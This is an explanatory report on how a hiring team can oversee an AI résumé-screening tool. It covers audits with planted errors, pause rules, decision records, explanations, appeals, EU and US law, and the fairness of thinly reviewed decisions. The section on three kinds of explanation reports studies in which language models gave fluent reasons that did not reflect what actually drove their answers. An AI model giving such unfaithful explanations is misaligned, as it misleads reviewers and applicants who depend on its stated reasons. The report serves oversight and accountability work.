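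The result also depends on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had moved some ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale, and counted only the 26 errors that a rater could verify from the video. When one of these errors was compared with a correct rating, both picked at random, the raters agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller errors would probably have been harder to spot.

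Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), an automated system for checking answers drawn from databases blocked at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI model actually produced. Baker should therefore use the tool's own past mistakes where she can.

She should also include applications whose summaries leave out something important. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may not share this weakness, but a reader who sees only the summary can't notice what it omits.

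### When to stop the tool

Nolan can pause all rejections without asking anyone, but a pause annoys the hiring managers, and he can easily find a reason to wait another month. Deciding in advance what would justify a pause makes it easier to call one.

If the tool's error rate stays at 6.25%, a monthly sample of 120 will contain seven or eight errors on average. If Nolan pauses the tool whenever he finds 14 or more, he will pause it needlessly in about 2% of months. If an update doubled the error rate, he would have a 65% chance of noticing in the first month. If he sampled only 47 and paused the tool at seven or more errors, he would have slightly more false alarms and only a 37% chance of noticing the change in the first month. Small samples are better for finding a tool that has always been poor than one that has recently got worse.

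Nolan could also use triggers that don't require a sample, such as pausing the rejections whenever the supplier installs an untested version or the reader is away and nobody is covering. Ghanem recommends comparing reviewers' median time with the time available for the decision. The reader has three minutes for each application, so Nolan could also pause the rejections if the reader's median time is under one minute.

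The team also needs a plan for working without the tool, because a team that can't do so will be reluctant to stop using it even when the rule requires it. Reading all 1,000 applications at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and the reader has only 40. If Nolan brought back one former reader for two days a week, the two readers would have nearly 110 hours between them, or about six and a half minutes for each application.

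### The applicant whose case nobody drew

A sample of 120 leaves 680 rejections that Nolan never sees. The reader wrongly left 20 people rejected, and each has a 15% chance of being in the sample, so on average Nolan finds three of them and misses 17. The sample gives him a good estimate of the error rate, but that doesn't help the inventory lead if she is one of the 17.

He can help some of them by using each error he finds to look for similar ones. If the sample includes someone else whom the tool rejected because of a warehouse job title, he can search all 800 applications for similar titles and reread those. He might then find the inventory lead even though she wasn't in the sample. Other mistakes have no searchable pattern, so the applicant has to ask for another review herself. She is unlikely to do that if she doesn't know that a tool marked her application or what it got wrong.

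## Records, explanations and appeals

Suppose the inventory lead writes in June to ask why the team turned her down in April. By then the reader has handled another 1,600 rejections and won't remember hers, so Peter Nolan can only work from what the team recorded at the time.

### What a usable record contains

The table shows two possible records of her case. For the fuller one, the reader had to enter her own view before the tool's mark appeared.

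| Field | A usable record | A record of a button press |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 412, warehouse supervisor | Application 412 |
| Tool version and settings | Version 5.3, cut-off score 60 | None |
| Inputs | Her CV and the tool's summary of it, both saved | None |
| Recommendation | Reject, score 41, "no stock-control experience" | Reject |
| Reviewer's own prior view | Unsure | None |
| Evidence opened | Summary only | None |
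| Time spent | 70 seconds | None |
| Final decision | Reject, 14 April, 10:42 | Confirmed, 14 April, 10:42 |
| Reason | "No stock control in summary" | None |
| Owner | Peter Nolan; the executive set the number of readers at one | The reader's username |

With the fuller record, Nolan can find the mistake in minutes. The CV describes her work as an inventory lead, but the summary leaves it out, and the reader never opened the CV. The reader was unsure until she saw the mark, so the mark may have determined her decision. The last row also names the person who decided that one reader would check 800 rejections a month. The other record proves only that somebody using the reader's account pressed a button at 10:42.

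Nolan has to run the same application through the same version of the tool to examine its part in the decision, which may be impossible by June. *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), points out that suppliers keep changing their models after release. It also found that few organisations yet record the model version, prompt and settings behind each output, and that no standard format exists for these records. The employer's contract should therefore require the supplier to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can complain.

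Chaturvedi and colleagues note that even a complete log doesn't establish that an output was correct. It also doesn't prove that anyone thought about the output. The reader may have spent her 70 seconds reading the summary or thinking about something else.

Software can fill in most of the fields, but the reader has to type her first view and her reason. If that takes 20 seconds a case, it uses about four and a half of her 40 hours a month. By the formula relating checking time to results, she would then miss about 22 of the 50 wrong rejections instead of 20. Judging first may prevent those two extra misses, since it makes reviewers harder to mislead. Nolan could also save time by asking for a written reason only when her final decision differs from her first view.

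### Three kinds of explanation

When the inventory lead asks why she was rejected, she could mean any of three things:

- how the model reached its output, for example that it found nothing in her CV that it recognised as stock control;
- why the employer decided as it did, which includes the job's requirements, the cut-off and the reader's reliance on a summary;
- what she could change or contest, such as the wording of her CV or the false statement that she has no stock-control experience.

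A perfect explanation of how the model works would not justify the employer's decision. It might show how much each word in her CV changed her score, but not why the job requires stock control, why the cut-off is 60 or why only one person reads the rejections. The people who made those choices have to defend them.

Language models also write fluent reasons that may not be faithful, meaning they may not match what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who added a bias to the questions, such as by suggesting a wrong answer. The bias influenced the models' answers, but their stated reasoning didn't reflect it. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

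Those experiments used models that are now old, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites newer work with similar results. In one 2026 study, models often kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Other studies found that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A screening tool's explanation of how it added up an applicant's years of experience is therefore probably more reliable than its explanation of why it rated her "a weak fit".

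An employer can test a stated reason without seeing inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors cited as decisive and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Nolan could add "responsible for stock control" to a copy of the inventory lead's CV and run the copy through the tool. If the tool still marked it "reject", the missing experience did not decide her case, or did not decide it alone. If the mark changed to "advance", the stated reason was faithful. It would still be false, because she had the experience all along, but it would be useful to her because it shows the mistake she needs to challenge.

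### Whether explanations help reviewers find errors

An explanation might help the reader spot a mistake, or it might just persuade her to agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the most recent experiment, in which about 200 people assessed claims with advice from an AI system. Those who received explanations found them helpful but relied on wrong advice about as much as those who received none.

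*Show me the evidence* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, suggests why the explanations did no harm. The explanations quoted parts of the evidence and described how each part affected the verdict, so people could look for inconsistencies. More general summaries had misled people in earlier studies. The paper also warns that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be very persuasive.

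Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the American law-school admission test.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
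| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors. Judging by these figures, the AI was right on only 60% of the questions, so people had good reason to doubt it, whereas the screening tool's rejections are right nearly 94% of the time. A test question also contains everything a person needs to check the argument, but a CV summary can omit a line that the reviewer needs.

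*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations with passages retrieved from the source documents. Both helped people check an AI's answers faster without reducing their overall accuracy, but people who saw a language model's explanations were worse at detecting its errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also supports showing evidence, based on cases where the AI had low confidence in its judgement. When that judgement was right, people who saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, alongside search results, were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without the AI's help. When it was wrong, the two groups scored 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. No other form of help tested improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

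Advice that is sometimes wrong can still help a reviewer overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the right ones than they lost from the wrong ones they followed. However, the AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement they checked. The screening reader's job is to find the cases the tool gets wrong.

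These experiments involved different tasks, but on balance their results support showing the screening reader evidence instead of a verdict with reasons. The tool could highlight the parts of each CV relevant to the job's requirements and leave out the red mark. But a tool that doesn't connect "inventory lead" with stock control wouldn't highlight that line, so the reader would still need to look at the whole CV.

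### Rights to an explanation in the EU

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

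The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

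The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not help an applicant if a person genuinely made the decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The inventory lead could ask what the tool recommended and what the reader did with the recommendation, but Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

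She probably cannot use this right yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and the recent amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) did delay the oversight duties and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk. Until those rules apply in December 2027, there seem to be no high-risk hiring tools for Article 86 to cover.

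### Evidence that can overturn a decision

An explanation could help the inventory lead get a different result next time, or help her show that this result was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call these aims recourse and contestability. In their notation, the screening tool marks an applicant "advance" if:

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

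Here *x̃* is the information the tool has about her, *p̂* is its estimate of the chance that she is suitable, and *τ* is the cut-off.

Suppose the employer tells her that the tool would have advanced her if her job title had been "stock controller". This is useful for recourse, because she can reword her CV, but it is weaker grounds for a challenge than it looks. Two nearly identical applications would get different results, so one of the results is probably wrong, but it might be the other one. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common methods of explaining models can establish only that there is an error somewhere near a person's case. They identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the employer's own standards:

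- incorrect information about the person, such as "no stock-control experience";
- evidence the employer neglected that would outweigh the rest, such as a reference from a warehouse manager;
- conflicting predictions from other models that have equally good support.

The inventory lead can easily prove the information was wrong if somebody tells her what the tool recorded. She is unlikely to have access to other models.

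### An appeal from start to finish

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, be unable to check the reasons, or have nowhere to appeal. Or the reviewer may have no clear standard for deciding the appeal, or a successful appeal may change nothing. The screening team could deal with most of these in its rejection letter:

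> We used software to help assess your application for warehouse supervisor. It recommended rejection because it found no stock-control experience, which the job requires. A member of staff read a summary of your application and agreed. If you think we made a mistake or overlooked something, you can reply within seven days. Ruth Baker, who took no part in the decision, will read your full application and answer within five working days. If she finds that you meet the requirements, we will interview you. We are keeping a place open until then.

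The letter gives the applicant a specific statement that she can check. "We had many strong candidates" would give her nothing to dispute.

Baker should read the application before she looks at the tool's mark or the reader's decision. She should ask whether the applicant meets the requirements, not whether the reader's decision was reasonable, because a reader who saw only a faulty summary may have made a reasonable decision that was still wrong.

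The team also needs a rule for when Baker misses her deadline or can't find the record. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and online platforms, describes one solution in its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026). It decides in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't provide the disputed content. It has made many such decisions, but users have complained that the process still falls short. A default decision helps only if the organisation acts on it, which for the screening team would mean giving the applicant an interview.

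A successful appeal, like an error found in a sample, can help the team find similar cases. The record shows that version 5.3 made the mistake. If the team installed that version three months earlier, it has produced about 2,400 rejections. If one in 20 of those was for a warehouse job, somebody would have to reread 120 applications, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each.

Stewart would also let people submit altered versions of their case to see whether the result changes, which would not require revealing how the model works. The inventory lead could try "stock controller" in her application herself. But unsuitable applicants could also use these tests to learn which words improve their results, so it might be better for Baker to run them on applicants' behalf.

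Stewart supports the argument for access to evidence with a survey of 168 legal disputes. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without it succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this doesn't show that access caused their success. A single researcher classified the cases, and in borderline ones counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases may be better able to make such claims.

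### What appeals reveal and whom they miss

Unusually detailed figures on appeals are available for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance for people on Medicare, the US public programme for older and disabled people. The plans often require approval before treatment. Some insurers use AI to review the requests, but the figures don't separate those decisions from the rest. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers all services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) describes government inspectors' figures for care after a hospital stay.

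| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials, leaving 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials.

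The 80.7% success rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. That share would be about 9% if every denial that nobody appealed was right. If those denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 3.3 million people were wrongly refused care. The truth is probably in between, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some denials were also reversed because the doctor supplied a missing document, not because the insurer had misjudged the request.

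A high success rate for appeals can also reflect the insurer's incentives. If an insurer upholds a Medicare Advantage denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. KFF suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that people do appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% and 43% in two markets without automatic independent review. Automatic review may lead insurers to consider appeals more carefully, but the rates may also differ because the markets cover different people and treatments.

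Appeals can correct many errors. Online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users have appealed since the EU gave them the right to do so, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). But appeals help only people who have the time, knowledge and confidence to use them. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost healthcare providers about half as much as the revenue at stake. *Fairness Drift* (2026) reports that in Cook County, Illinois, owners of more valuable homes appeal their property-tax assessments more often and gain more when they do. Even so, their appeals did not undo most of the benefit of a reform that had made the original assessments fairer.

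In the screening team, 20 of the 770 rejections that stand after review are wrong. If 11.5% of the 770 applicants appealed, and suitable and unsuitable applicants were equally likely to do so, Baker would have about 89 appeals. Reviewing them would take her nearly 15 hours and reverse two or three wrong rejections. Nolan might take the success rate of under 3% as proof that the team rarely makes mistakes, although 17 or 18 suitable people would still be rejected. Suitable applicants may be more likely to appeal, but applicants seldom have someone who can appeal for them, as a patient's doctor can.

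### The costs of keeping records

Records that let Nolan reconstruct a decision also contain the applicant's work history and perhaps details of her health or family. The longer the team keeps these records, the more people a leak could harm, but if the team deletes them too soon, nobody can reread similar cases. The team could keep full applications until the deadline for complaints has passed, and then keep only the tool's version, the decision and the type of error. Only people who handle appeals or checks need access to applicants' names.

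Keeping this record also means monitoring the reader. If her employer uses the time she spends and the files she opens to rank or discipline her, she may leave each file open for three minutes while doing something else, or enter "unsure" every time so that nobody can accuse her of changing her mind. Nolan has good reason to know whether the typical rejection gets three minutes or ten seconds, but he doesn't need a live view of her screen. She should be able to see what the software records about her and add to it, for instance by noting that she had 300 applications to finish that day.

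Finally, an employer may write records to protect itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest way to support accountability and the one most easily mistaken for accountability itself. If the tool drafts the reader's reason and she only has to accept it, the file will contain 800 well-written justifications for decisions she may never have considered. A manager who expects a lawsuit may also prefer not to record that one person was checking 800 rejections. The software can make self-protective records harder to produce by saving the reader's words as she enters them and marking any later change with a name and date. An auditor can then compare a few of her reasons with the original applications. A reason such as "No stock control in summary" is embarrassing for the employer, but it is more useful to the inventory lead than a polished paragraph about the strength of the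 other candidates.

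## Whether thinly reviewed decisions treat people equally

The tool rejected the inventory lead because it did not recognise her job title. If that title is common in warehouses where most workers belong to one ethnic minority, the tool will keep wrongly rejecting members of that minority, even though it does not use ethnicity. The reader can then reduce or increase this disparity, because she may correct the tool's errors more often for one group than for another.

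Suppose 600 of the month's 1,000 applicants belong to group A and 400 to group B, and a fifth of each group is suitable: 120 people in A and 80 in B. The tool advances 138 applicants from A and 62 from B. Of the 50 suitable applicants it wrongly rejects, 20 are from A and 30 are from B, so it rejects 17% of the suitable applicants in A and 38% of those in B.

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance. The tool's selection rate is 23% for A and 15.5% for B, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.67. The table shows how the ratio changes if the reader advances some of the wrongly rejected applicants and none of the correctly rejected ones.

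| Whom the reader rescues | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 138 (23%) | 62 (15.5%) | 0.67 |
| 15 from each group | 153 (25.5%) | 77 (19.3%) | 0.75 |
| 60% of each group (12 and 18) | 150 (25%) | 80 (20%) | 0.80 |
| Everyone | 158 (26.3%) | 92 (23%) | 0.87 |

If one reader rescues 15 people from each group and another rescues 60% of each group, both save 30 of the 50, so an employer that measured only the overall catch rate could not tell them apart. But the first reader catches 75% of the 20 errors against A and only 50% of the 30 against B. She need not be prejudiced to do this. Suppose 12 of the 15 summaries that omit an applicant's relevant experience describe people from B. If she misses those 15 errors and catches six in seven of the rest, whichever group they affect, she will rescue about 15 people from each group.

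Even if the reader reverses every mistaken rejection, the ratio reaches only 0.87, because the tool also advances some unsuitable applicants. In this example, it advances 38 from A and 12 from B, and a reader who sees only rejections never reviews them.

Using fewer reviewers can itself widen the gap. Three independent readers who each caught 60% of the errors in both groups would bring the ratio to 0.86, while one such reader would bring it to 0.80. With one reader instead of three, A loses about 7 more suitable applicants a month and B, the smaller group, loses about 10 more.

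### When the tool prefers one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a tool's racial preference or adopt it. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two were white and two belonged to another group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and these four had equally good CVs. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Any sensible choice of three therefore had to favour one race.

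The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They based the "moderate" bias on measurements of how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates. The table gives the results for the well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
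| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People's choices also followed the AI's recommendations for low-paid jobs, although some differences involving moderate bias were not statistically significant. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

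Before choosing, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, here to detect unconscious associations between race and status. Taking it first seemed to shift choices about 13 percentage points away from the usual stereotypes. The University of Washington summarized this as bias having "dropped 13%", which is too strong because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift was also in stereotyped choices generally, not in how closely people followed the AI. For Asian candidates, it came from people choosing them less often for low-paid jobs, which is a doubtful improvement.

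The four main candidates in the experiment were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment is strong evidence that a biased tool can decide close cases, but it does not show that a reviewer would uphold a plainly wrong rejection. Research on automation bias suggests that reviewers often would.

### Judges and risk scores

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool courts used to predict reoffending, made different errors for different races. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

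Judges can add a second disparity when they decide whether to follow a risk score. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without upfront payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. The economist Alex Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

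The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the same reform and found no effect on the racial gap in detention once she accounted for regional trends. Judges in rural areas, where most defendants were white, had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in cities. A gap can therefore grow across an organisation even if each reviewer treats both groups alike, because the more lenient reviewers may see more people from one group. The screening team's employer could have this problem if its offices used the same tool but some reviewed rejections more carefully than others.

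### Warning reviewers that the tool may be biased

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct remedy by showing people a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Each participant made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart, in varying order. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the bias figures at random.

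| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | About 27 points | About 19 points | About 14 points |

The gap in accuracy between Black and white parole candidates probably shrank because participants made more decisions, though Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. Each participant's gap is the difference between their accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which is higher. A person who makes eight decisions judges only four people of each race, so getting three right in one group and two in the other produces a gap of 25 points. The last row of the table shows the average gap we would expect from people who were 60% accurate for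 both races, and it falls almost as steeply as the reported gap as the number of decisions rises.

The researchers say a simulation before the study found that this extra variability was not significant. But the reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so they are poor evidence that the charts reduced bias. With the chart, people agreed with the AI about as often as without it (57% and 59%) and found the system harder to use.

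### The four-fifths rule

An employer can make the same mistake with its own figures if it relies on a simple ratio. The best-known test is the American four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages that group, which is called adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

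The screening tool fails this test with a ratio of 0.67. The team still fails if the reader rescues 15 people from each group, and just passes if she rescues 60% of each. Suitable applicants can have unequal chances even when the team passes. At 0.80, the team turns away 15% of the suitable applicants in B and less than 7% of those in A.

The team could also pass by advancing unsuitable applicants. If the reader had rescued 15 people from each group, she could reach four-fifths by advancing five unsuitable applicants from B. Daish and colleagues describe an alternative measure, equality of opportunity, which compares only the people who qualify. It fits the team's problem better, but using it requires finding out which rejected applicants were suitable.

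The rule is also less sensitive to differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If an employer advanced 98% of group A and 80% of group B, the ratio would be 0.82, even though the employer would be rejecting people from group B ten times as often.

The rule's future is in doubt because in June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines containing it were unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that making employers liable for unequal results, regardless of their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

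The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the underlying statute, so applicants and state agencies could still bring claims over unequal results. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers to keep monitoring their selection tools despite the DOJ opinion.

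The Office of Legal Counsel has a reasonable concern about employers that adjust decisions until the ratio looks right. Lowering the cut-off score only for group B would do that. Correcting the tool so that it recognises "inventory lead" is different, because it fixes a mistake about everyone with that title, whatever their race. Peter Nolan can use a low ratio as a reason to look for errors without making the ratio his target.

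### Too few cases to tell

Suppose 30 people from group A and 20 from group B apply for one vacancy, and the tool advances seven from A and three from B. The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.64, but advancing one more person from B would raise it to 0.86. Even a tool that gave everyone a 20% chance of advancing would leave B below four-fifths of A's rate in about 37% of such vacancies. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many cases of real discrimination and often flags fair procedures.

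The team can learn more from a month's 1,000 applications. If the tool treated both groups equally, a gap as large as 23% against 15.5% would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. After a reader rescues 60% of each group, the rates are 25% and 20%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which most researchers would not call statistically significant. Three months of the same figures would make chance a very unlikely explanation.

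Pooling can create a false alarm, however, if the groups apply for different jobs. The tool's totals could look exactly the same if it treated both groups equally in every job:

| Job | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 117 of 390 | 33 of 110 | 30% |
| Sales | 21 of 210 | 29 of 290 | 10% |
| Total | 138 of 600 (23%) | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | – |

Here B has a lower overall rate only because more of its members apply for the job that is harder to get. Nolan should therefore compare the groups within each kind of job before combining the results.

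It is much harder to measure whether the reader corrects errors equally often for both groups. Nolan's monthly sample of 120 rejections contains, on average, only three errors that she missed. Planted errors give him more cases to compare. But even if the reader caught 75% of the errors against A and 50% of those against B, Ruth Baker would need to plant about 58 in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At a total of 20 a month, that would take nearly six months.

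### Getting evidence from outside the team

Several employers that use the same tool could share an audit. Six similar teams could together plant as many errors in one month as the screening team could in six months. But the result would be an average across their readers, so it might not reveal a reader who corrects errors unequally.

The supplier has the most data because it can combine the tool's marks from all its customers, but it may not know which rejections were wrong or which ones a reader reversed. Employers also need a way to check the supplier's claims, and Wilson and colleagues note that independent fairness audits of hiring tools are extremely rare.

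These comparisons require the employer to know which group each applicant belongs to. It can ask applicants on a voluntary form that the reader never sees, but people who decline may differ from those who answer.

Matched test applications avoid this problem. The employer submits two versions of the same application that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's group. Matching applications takes care. Wilson and colleagues had 40 people rate work histories without names, and chose those with the most similar ratings for each occupation. They removed employment dates because raters had used them to judge quality. Then they added names and memberships of student and heritage groups to suggest each man's race.

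Suppose the team runs 100 matched pairs through the tool. In 15 pairs it advances only the version from A, and in three pairs only the version from B. If the tool were equally likely to advance either version, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The test needs far fewer cases than a comparison of real applicants because it compares each application with its matched version.

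Baker could test the reader in the same way by planting the two versions in the reader's queue several months apart, both marked "reject". If the reader saw them in the same week, she might notice.

Changing only the name would not reveal the inventory lead's problem, because the tool would misread her job title in both versions. So some pairs should describe the same experience in words that different groups tend to use, such as "inventory lead" and "stock controller".

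### Whether fewer reviewers could be fairer

People were biased before employers had AI tools. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Every reviewer with discretion could act on such a bias, so removing a review layer might make decisions more equal.

Field evidence for this comes from lending. Sabrina Howell and colleagues, in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the government-backed loans made to small US businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. But the government bore the credit risk, so lenders had little need to judge which borrowers were likely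 to repay. A hiring tool, by contrast, has to judge who is suitable, and can be biased in doing so.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues also partly supports the opposing case. Recommendations that favoured non-white candidates led people to favour those candidates too, and Wilson told the university that well-tuned models could make people's decisions less biased. This is a good reason to improve the tool, but it does little to justify removing the reviewer, because participants without AI showed no significant racial preference.

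Whether removing a reviewer helps depends partly on what she can do. The screening reader can only rescue people. If she rescued 15 applicants from A and six from B, the ratio of B's selection rate to A's would fall slightly, from 0.674 to 0.667. Removing her would make the rates a little more equal, but only by taking interviews away from 21 suitable people, including six from B, the group that was already worse off.

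A hiring manager who can remove applicants from the tool's "advance" list has the opposite power. If he removed 10% of the applicants from A and 20% of those from B without a good reason, the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.60. Taking away his discretion would restore interviews to about 12 people from B. An employer that wants to reduce human bias should start by limiting the discretion of people who can reject applicants, and keep the reader who can only reinstate them.
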